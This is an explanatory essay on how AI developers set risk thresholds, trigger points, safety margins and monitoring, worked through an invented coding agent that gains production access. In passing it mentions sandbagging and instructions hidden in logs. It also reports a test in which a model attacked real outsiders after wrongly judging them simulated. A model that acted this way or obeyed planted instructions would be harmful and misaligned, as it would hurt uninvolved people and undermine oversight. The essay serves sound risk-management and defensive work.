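The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The levels apply separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second group, called "research categories", for risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand well or can't test adequately, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

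Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*, and like OpenAI's, they describe a model's ability before safeguards. When the company introduced them in 2024, it defined them as levels at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and it set them separately for each area of risk. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Only the misalignment threshold depends directly on how much access people have given a system.

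The developers differ more in what follows from a risk level. OpenAI's levels determine when safeguards must be in place. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, bases the safeguards themselves on the model's stage. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when it offers them to outside customers. Anthropic pairs each threshold with its own plans and with an argument that it thinks any developer should be able to make.

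All of these definitions are provisional. Constantin reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023 and that the company began rewriting it in August 2026 because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. A record that lists a level only as "High" could therefore become ambiguous, so it should also include the framework version.

### Anthropic's move from labels to arguments

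Anthropic has published the longest record of such changes. Its first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or the safeguards that kind of model needed. In October 2024 the company kept the term for safeguards only and defined capability thresholds separately, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities rather than to broad classes of model.

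The same revision removed specific tests from the policy. Anthropic had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. For example, in a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered better. On one reading of the policy, the company should have amended the policy first, so the replacement may have breached it.

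A label's meaning can also change while the label stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Critics can dispute that reasoning because Anthropic specified the threat. But someone who knew only the label would not have noticed that ASL-3 now required protection against fewer kinds of attacker.

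In February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future capability levels would require. It still uses "ASL-3" for protections already in place, which it has committed to maintain or improve. For greater capabilities, it describes the argument a developer should make and which attackers it should cover. At the lower weapons threshold, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. At the higher threshold, the argument has to hold for well-funded groups.

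Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that fixed lists for future models had proved too rigid. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) added that models could approach a threshold without anyone knowing whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The company also thought it could not meet some of the higher security standards alone.

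It is harder to hold a company to an argument than to a list. An auditor can check whether a company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, but the two may disagree about whether the company's argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund object that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because it requires outside review only under narrow conditions.

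The objection is a good one, but the old lists were weaker than they looked. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, so nobody could have checked them. They also report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. (The rewrite also dropped the implied promise to pause, which caused a wider dispute.)

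An organization can keep both a list of its current safeguards, detailed enough for an auditor to check, and an argument for why they are sufficient. An auditor who finds the argument weak can still report that a safeguard is missing.

### Keeping a safety case current

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power call this kind of argument a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. If the context changes, the argument may no longer apply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines both deployment and development broadly, so that deployment includes applying a system to certain real-world tasks and development includes fine-tuning. On those definitions, a company may need to revisit the case when it applies an old model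 to a new task.

Linking each claim in a safety case to its evidence makes the case practical to revise. Suppose the main claim is that a coding agent won't cause lasting damage. That claim rests on a second one, that the agent can't reach live systems, and the evidence for the second claim is a list of the passwords the agent holds. When the list changes, its owner can follow the links back to the main claim and see that it has lost its support.

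OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea during training. The company thinks developers should complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It treats full safety cases as a goal because new and complex behavior at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜 describes two provisions that help keep a case current. Someone from another team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff must immediately start a plan to pause every affected training run.

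### A coding agent gets access to live systems

The following records, with invented details, are for a company that uses a coding agent from an outside supplier. In March the agent can only propose changes to code. In April the operations team wants the agent to also fix outages at night, so the agent needs access to production, the live systems that customers use.

| Entry | 1 March: proposes code | 14 April: also acts on production |
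|---|---|---|
| Unit | Model version A with a code repository and a test environment, fixing bugs for one team | The same model version, now also with passwords for three live services, repairing outages |
| Threat | A faulty or insecure change reaches customers | An outage, data loss or leak, through a mistake or through instructions an outsider has hidden in a log |
| Level before safeguards | Medium | High |
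| Level after safeguards | Low | Medium, provisional |
| Safeguards | A person approves every change | A person approves every deletion or export of data; hourly backups; logs the agent can't edit |
| Evidence | 400 changes in February. Reviewers found serious faults in 6 and stopped them | 40 staged outages in April on a copy of production. The agent fixed 29, worsened 2 and made no difference to 9. Hidden instructions: not tested |
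| Assumptions, and what would prove them wrong | Reviewers read every change (a log entry with no reviewer). The agent can't reach production (anyone gives it a live password). The model is the one the company tested (a new version number, or different results on a fixed set of tasks) | Staff can undo any permitted action in ten minutes (a drill takes longer). The passwords open only three services (an access check finds a fourth). Staff read requests before approving them (someone approves a harmful request planted as a test). The model is the one the company tested (as in March) |
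| Forecast | Serious faults in under 3% of changes; none reaches customers | The agent worsens no more than 1 of the first 20 real outages |
| Owner | Head of developer tools | Head of operations |
| Expiry | 31 May | 14 May |

The model is the same in both records, so a company that rated only models would have left the agent at "low". A company that rated uses might also have left it there, since repairing an outage could be classified as coding. The March record's assumption about production stops being true as soon as someone issues a live password, so the rating ends that day, almost seven weeks before its expiry date. Ideally, the request for the password would prompt staff to write the new record before anyone grants the request.

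Little of the February evidence still applies, because it concerns code that a person read before it took effect. The April evidence is more limited. If the staged outages were independent and resembled real ones, two failures in 40 would be compatible (at 95 percent confidence) with a true failure rate from under 1 percent to about 17 percent. The new level is therefore provisional and lasts only 30 days. The owner changes because the head of developer tools can't revoke a production password. A stricter company would withhold the passwords until someone had tested the agent against hidden instructions, and anyone arguing for that can cite the "not tested" entry.

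## Step two: set the trigger points

The owner of the coding agent's April record can watch for events, such as an access check that finds a fourth password. Rising ability is harder to handle because it has no obvious date and good safeguards can take months to build. A usable trigger point specifies what staff measure, the value that requires action, the action and its deadline. A trigger point such as "Reassess if capabilities increase significantly" specifies only the action.

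### What can serve as a trigger

Test scores are the most direct trigger. One widely cited score is the *time horizon*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take human experts five hours, and models usually finish much faster.

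A test can give warning before anyone is harmed, but only about abilities that someone tests. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, and it skips some models. The choice of test also matters. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that progress sped up around 2024 on several measures, but not on an index of coding tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. A company that relied only on that index would have noticed no acceleration.

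A developer knows how much computing power a training run will use before the run begins, so a compute trigger gives the earliest warning. But a trigger that counts only the initial training run misses improvements from other sources, such as heavier reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning, and using more computing power to answer each question. Epoch AI notes that all three coincided with the 2024 acceleration.

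Retesting on a fixed schedule catches changes that nobody noticed, including better ways of using an old model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve developers' policies. Microsoft promises to retest models at least every six months, partly to see what fine-tuning and new tools have added. Naver, a South Korean company, retests every three months or when performance has risen sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for committing to a testing schedule. A fixed schedule misses whatever happens between tests, and if ability doubles every 105 days, it more than triples during a six-month gap.

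Triggers based on new access or growing use need no safety margin because the organization controls both. It can refuse an agent the password to a live system, or cap the number of agents, until the safeguards are ready. But an access trigger works only when someone has to request access, so it misses an agent that gets into a live system through a misconfigured account. A trigger based on the scale of use catches risks that grow as people rely on a system more. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Scale triggers miss harms that a single user can cause.

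Incidents expose problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after the harm is done. For something like a biological weapon, the safeguards should prevent even the first incident. Near misses are more common and do less harm. The coding agent's record includes a forecast that under 3 percent of its changes will have serious faults, so its owner could start a review in any month when reviewers block more than 3 percent for such faults. This works only while reviewers keep checking, because a fall in reported faults may just mean that they have stopped.

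The last kind of trigger is an event outside the organization, such as the release of a powerful model with open weights. Such a release immediately raises a company's exposure to attack, whichever models the company uses. It can also give a developer a reason to relax. Under Meta's framework, a model's rating depends partly on whether it would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a rival's release could lower the rating of Meta's own model. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. An outside event should therefore start a reassessment but not change the rating by itself.

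Since every kind misses something, most ratings need several triggers, and whichever comes first should start the action.

### Triggers in fisheries, parks and flood defense

Many fisheries use a *harvest control rule*, a formula agreed before the season that sets the allowed catch from the estimated size of a fish stock. Under the "40-10" rule for groundfish off the US Pacific coast, managers allow the full catch while the stock is above 40 percent of its estimated unfished size. Below that, they cut the catch on a sliding scale that reaches zero at 10 percent. The first cuts are small and come long before the stock is in danger, so a wrong estimate near 40 percent reduces the fleet's catch only slightly. Managers can also test a rule on simulated stocks, with realistic errors in the counts, before they apply it to real ones.

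The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic, estimates a limit below which a fish stock may stop replenishing itself, then sets a higher, precautionary level to allow for counting error. If the estimates typically err by about 20 percent, the precautionary level is about 1.4 times the limit. A stock that scientists estimate to be at that level then has only about a 5 percent chance of being below the limit. This margin can't compensate for a badly wrong estimate. Canadian scientists overestimated the northern cod stock in the 1980s, partly because trawlers kept finding dense schools while the total shrank, and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

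South Africa's Kruger National Park uses *thresholds of potential concern*, which are upper and lower limits on indicators of the state of its rivers, vegetation and animals. When an indicator crosses a limit, or a model predicts that it soon will, scientists investigate the cause. Managers then either act or conclude that the limit was wrong and revise it. The park treats each limit as a hypothesis about how much change the ecosystem can tolerate, so it can learn even from a false alarm.

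Kruger's managers remain free to choose what to do. *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2012) examines a stricter design, in which US agencies negotiate commitments in advance and specify what they will do if monitoring shows a given result. Nie and Schultz considered whether such triggers make agencies more accountable, and concluded that the triggers make agencies more certain to act. The dam operators on the Columbia River, whose promises a judge criticized as "vague", had made no such commitment.

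*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) accounts for how long the next action takes to prepare. The paper applies its method to water management in the Rhine delta. A flood defense works only up to some sea level or river flow, which the paper calls its *adaptation tipping point*. Planners map which measures could take over at that point and which early choices would rule out later ones. They then watch for signs that the tipping point is approaching and start the next measure early enough to finish it before then. Because the plan depends on conditions rather than dates, the work starts sooner if the sea rises faster.

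AI safeguards also have tipping points. Suppose reviewers can properly read 600 code changes a month, and the agent proposes 400, a number that doubles every six months. The reviewers will reach their limit in about three and a half months. If the company needs four months to build an automated checker, it should already have started.

### How far ahead of the threshold

The same reasoning gives a formula for the safety margin. If ability doubles every D days, it multiplies by 2^(t/D) in t days. Over a response time of R days, it multiplies by 2^(R/D). For the model to stay below the threshold until the safeguards are ready, the trigger can be no higher than:

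trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(R/D)

An organization might face a doubling time of 105 days and test every 90 days. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test and nobody finds out for 90 days. Deciding takes 30 more days, and putting the safeguards in place takes another 90. R is then 210 days, or two doublings, so the trigger should be one quarter of the threshold. If the threshold is a 40-hour time horizon, about a working week, the trigger is 10 hours.

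If the doubling time halves, ability doubles four times in those 210 days, and the trigger falls to one sixteenth of the threshold, or 2.5 hours. An organization can partly offset this by responding faster. If it builds safeguards in advance and can switch them on in 30 days instead of 90, R falls to 150 days and, at the original doubling time, the trigger rises from 25 to 37 percent of the threshold. Monthly testing would also save 60 days.

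The right doubling time is uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and published three estimates, each using a different starting point for the trend.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Trigger with a 210-day response, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48% |
| 2023 | 131 days | 33% |
| 2024 | 89 days | 19% |

The 105 days in the example fall between the last two. For a trigger that has to work next year, the most recent trend is the safer choice, because safeguards will be late if growth is faster than assumed. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

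The halved doubling time is a realistic case too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is for a general capability index, and time horizons may not speed up by the same factor. Outsiders also have trouble checking it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. An organization that recalculates its triggers whenever it gets a new estimate of the doubling time doesn't have to settle in advance whether it has halved.

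### Allowing for measurement error

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper bound is 3.4 times the estimate. To respond in time even if a model's true time horizon is at the upper bound, an organization has to divide its trigger by another 3.4. A trigger set at one quarter of the threshold then drops to about one fourteenth, or 2.9 hours for a 40-hour threshold.

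Dividing the trigger by a fixed 3.4 would soon give an outdated threshold, because the intervals change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate on METR's original tasks and 2.3 times on the revised ones. It is simpler to keep the trigger at 10 hours and compare each new model's upper bound with it.

METR's published estimates show how both versions of the rule would have worked for a 40-hour threshold. If the company had compared only the central estimate with the 10-hour trigger, Claude Opus 4.6 would have set it off on 20 February 2026, when METR published its result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate as about 12 hours. If the company had compared the upper bound, Opus 4.5 would have set off the trigger on 19 December 2025. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper bound of 20 hours 25 minutes.

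Anthropic launched a later version of Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives that version a predicted horizon of 40.3 hours, extrapolated from a broader capability index. The company would have had 46 days' notice with the central estimate and 109 days with the upper bound. It needed 120 days to decide and put safeguards in place, so even with the upper bound it would have been 11 days late. Between Opus 4.5 and the launch version of Mythos Preview, the horizon would have doubled about three times, far faster than once every 105 days. The prediction could be wrong, though, since METR considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours.

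An error in the measure can shift every model's time horizon at once. METR estimates human completion times from few attempts, and sometimes by guesswork. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 105 days, an error of that size would shift the warning by about four months.

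Replacing test tasks can have a similar effect. When METR revised its tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. A three-hour trigger would have gone off solely because of the revision. A trigger should therefore specify the test version, and staff should recalculate the trigger when the test changes.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic wrote a fixed margin into its first policy in 2023. The policy required new tests every three months and with every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. To pass, a model had to be far enough below the dangerous level that it would stay below it after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which left some room if the next test was late.

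In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one area of risk to establish this sixfold buffer. Staff had no method for confidently predicting what a larger model could do, so they relied on observed results and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale. It dropped the sixfold requirement from the new policy but noted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

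Anthropic set the margin in compute but the threshold in capability, so someone had to forecast how much more a model could do with six times the compute. Setting the margin in the same units as the threshold avoids that forecast, but it requires a test with a graded score. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a failing model is to passing.

Anthropic also reported that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because staff wanted more time for elicitation. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Better elicitation may justify the change, but in the example above, a 180-day interval would lengthen R to 300 days and lower the trigger from a quarter of the threshold to about a seventh.

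### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that ability rises smoothly, but organizations encounter it one model at a time. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. On the Zero Energy range, the success rate jumped from zero to 100 percent between models, so a trigger set at 25 percent would have given no warning, though one based on the number of steps completed might have.

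To allow for jumps, an organization can look up the largest recent increase from one leading model to the next. If that was threefold, the trigger should be at a third of the threshold or lower, even if the formula allows a higher one. Otherwise a model just below the trigger could have a successor above the threshold. A developer can also test unfinished versions during training and hold back a model that is past the threshold. A company defending itself against attackers who use someone else's model can't do either.

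Equal multiples on a scale may also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company with a 30-minute threshold and a trigger at 7.5 minutes would have had much less warning than the formula predicted.

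Percentage scores need different treatment because they can't double indefinitely. One option is to apply the formula to the odds of success. If the threshold is 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1, and a quarter of that is 1 to 1, or 50 percent. This works only if the odds have been growing at a steady rate.

Some thresholds have no scale. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and nobody knows what a quarter of that would be. An organization can instead choose an earlier stage of the same work as its trigger. For automated research, Anthropic's policy similarly raises the possibility of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would require milder safeguards.

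### Automatic or discretionary

Some triggers lead to a fixed action, and others only require someone to consider one. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. In its framework, xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether xAI had kept that promise.

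Automatic triggers are easier to check, and they protect the person who would otherwise have to recommend a delay. But any flaw in the test becomes a flaw in the trigger. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed its thresholds. If that is right, a company that permanently tied a costly action to one score would sometimes act on a bad test.

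Kruger's design suggests a compromise in which the response starts automatically but people decide whether to raise the risk level. When a model passes the trigger, staff could immediately stop granting it new access and begin detailed tests and work on safeguards. These steps require few resources and are reversible. If people miss the deadline for deciding, the stricter safeguards apply.

An organization can set a firm deadline and still have discretion over when it starts. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed. But its policy sets no deadline for making that determination. An organization can close this gap by counting from the date a test result first passes the trigger.

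### False alarms and misses

A lower trigger means fewer misses and more false alarms. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and waiting costs p × M, so acting is cheaper when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a false alarm costs $1 million and a miss costs $49 million, the organization should act once the probability exceeds 2 percent. If the two cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent. Few organizations can estimate M reliably, but a rough ratio of F to M helps them decide whether to use the central estimate or the upper bound.

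False alarms could be common. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with company data on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the threshold is about everyday research work, a 33-fold overstatement would set off the trigger about five doublings early, which is nearly a year and a half at a doubling time of 105 days. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from other test scores, so part of the gap may come from his method. But METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy ones.

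How much this matters depends on the threat. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of METR's November update, in which models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A trigger based on coding scores may therefore go off far too early for a threat that depends on good research judgment. I would accept more false alarms for network break-ins, which are closer to the tasks models do well on because the attacker can tell at once whether a step has worked.

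People start to ignore alarms after too many false ones. With a sliding scale, like the one in the groundfish rule, early alarms require little work. The organization could rerun its tests at one fourteenth of the threshold, start building safeguards at a quarter, and restrict access at half. With a 40-hour threshold, those points are 2.9, 10 and 20 hours.

### Triggers that rest on forecasts

Some plans use a predicted date as the trigger, such as "build the stronger safeguards in 2027, when we expect to need them". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated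 it.

Most forecasters on one panel expected AI to reach an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. A company that had scheduled its safeguards for December would have gone without them for eight months. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

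Even experts with recent data can make this mistake. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Todd attributes many of his errors to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new one.

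A forecast can still be useful as an additional trigger. If it predicts that a model will cross the threshold in less than one response time, the organization should start work even though no model has reached the measured trigger. A reassuring forecast shouldn't delay action once a model has reached that trigger. Kruger's managers likewise respond to both predicted and observed crossings.

Todd was scoring himself, and the period was short. Progress also sped up during it, so forecasters may overshoot if progress slows down. Forecasts of AI's effects were more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. A company might therefore reasonably rely more on forecasts of how widely its staff will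 use a system than on forecasts of what the next model will be able to do.

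## Step three: monitor what the triggers depend on

A company with a trigger at a 10-hour time horizon needs someone to look up the horizon of each new model and compare it with the trigger. Every trigger needs a measurement, an owner, a frequency and a budget. The owner has to report the number even when it hasn't changed for months. The wait between measurements is part of the response time, so the frequency affects how quickly the company can respond. The budget covers staff time and computing, and it needs protecting because a lack of money for monitoring was one of the main reasons ecology programs failed.

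### Mapping triggers to measurements

Putting the triggers in a table makes gaps easier to find. This one covers the coding agent's April record, again with invented details.

| Trigger | Measurement | Owner | Frequency | Budget | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's passwords open a fourth service | Automated access check | Security engineer | Daily | 1 hour a month | Accounts that nobody has listed |
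| Undoing an action takes over ten minutes | Restore drill | Head of operations | Monthly | 1 day a month | Actions the drill leaves out |
| Someone approves a harmful request planted as a test | 20 planted requests | Security engineer | Monthly | 2 days a month | Approval rates below about 15% |
| The supplier changes the model | Version number and a fixed set of tasks | Head of developer tools | Weekly | 3 hours and $200 a month | Changes that don't affect those tasks |
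| The agent worsens 2 of its first 20 real outages | Review of each outage | Head of operations | After each outage | 1 hour per outage | Damage that appears after the review |
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a log | None | None | None | None | Everything |

The April record listed hidden instructions as "not tested". That threat also has no owner or budget, so it will probably stay untested until someone assigns both. The table also shows that the head of operations, whose team wanted the agent, takes two of the measurements that could lead the company to restrict it. This is a conflict of interest, so the company might give one of those measurements to somebody else.

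Staff should then list the measurements they already take and the trigger that uses each one. Some measurements will have no trigger, like the snake counts at June's land agency. Staff can stop taking those or write a trigger for them.

### How many trials a measurement needs

Suppose a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent trials. If its true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

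95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. If staff reject all 20 planted requests, their true approval rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes 300 trials without a failure. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 actions, even 300 trials have only a 26 percent chance of revealing it, but an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will do it about once a day.

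Comparing two models takes more data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation is:

trials per model ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A company therefore needs about 750 trials of each model to tell a 3 percent fault rate from a 6 percent one. The coding agent proposes about 400 changes a month, so collecting enough from a new version would take almost two months, and the supplier might have replaced that version by then. The company could run old tasks through the new version in a test environment, which is faster but less realistic. It could also settle for detecting only larger changes, since telling 3 percent from 12 percent takes only about 130 trials per model.

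These formulas assume that the trials are independent and that someone notices every fault. If the model behaves the same way every time it runs a task, 300 runs spread over ten tasks may provide little more information than ten runs. If reviewers catch only half of the faults that colleagues plant to test them, the upper bound after finding no faults in the trials doubles to 6 ÷ n.

### Where the evidence comes from

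Capability tests are usually the fastest source of evidence. A developer can run them on an unfinished model and repeat them with one thing changed, but the tasks differ from real work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on its fixes. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass. Tests of AI research ability are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) observes that most have no human score for comparison, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent that solves textbook problems well might still be unable to improve a leading developer's highly optimized code.

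Many thresholds concern how much more people can do with a model than without it. Studies of people using the model measure this directly, but they are difficult to run accurately. In a February progress report, METR (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models speed up software developers materially, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. METR also calls this type of randomized trial unreliable now that developers run several agents at once. Asking people to estimate their own gains is quicker. One such estimate, for Mythos Preview, was around fourfold, and another, from METR's own research, was around twofold. Both were reported with advice to interpret them very cautiously.

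Usage data cover real work and take little effort to collect, but they don't show what would have happened without the model. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Both figures can describe the same staff, so a trigger based on "productivity" has to specify which kind of measure it uses.

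Investigators can build a repeatable test from a single incident. In July 2026, during a cyber test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A company that uses one of those other models therefore has a reason to test it, even if the company has had no incident of its own.

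A developer's staff often use a model before customers do. Their logs can therefore reveal problems before release, provided that someone reads them.

Outside testers have less reason to want a low rating, but they depend on the developer for access and information. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected abilities and how OpenAI had elicited them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are rising sharply and that some testers get far less time with a model before its release. A developer that relies on outside testing should include the testers' access dates and computing budget in its release schedule.

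### Pretraining loss as a leading indicator

Leading indicators give an organization time to act, and lagging indicators help it check whether the leading ones were useful. An event can be both. If an agent deletes the wrong files while its developer is using it internally, the developer learns of the problem too late to save those files but in time to protect its customers.

OpenAI released an unusually early indicator in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate".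 They do this for every token in a sample text and average the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent probability would have a loss of 0.69.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), analyzes loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

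A developer can measure loss before the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, begins. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, which can be a great deal. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A company whose only trigger was loss would have missed most of the progress between those two models.

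There are several explanations for the break in February, and they lead to different forecasts. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the decline should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas it should continue if AI is speeding up the research itself. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. If Ord is right, a larger sample might show no break.

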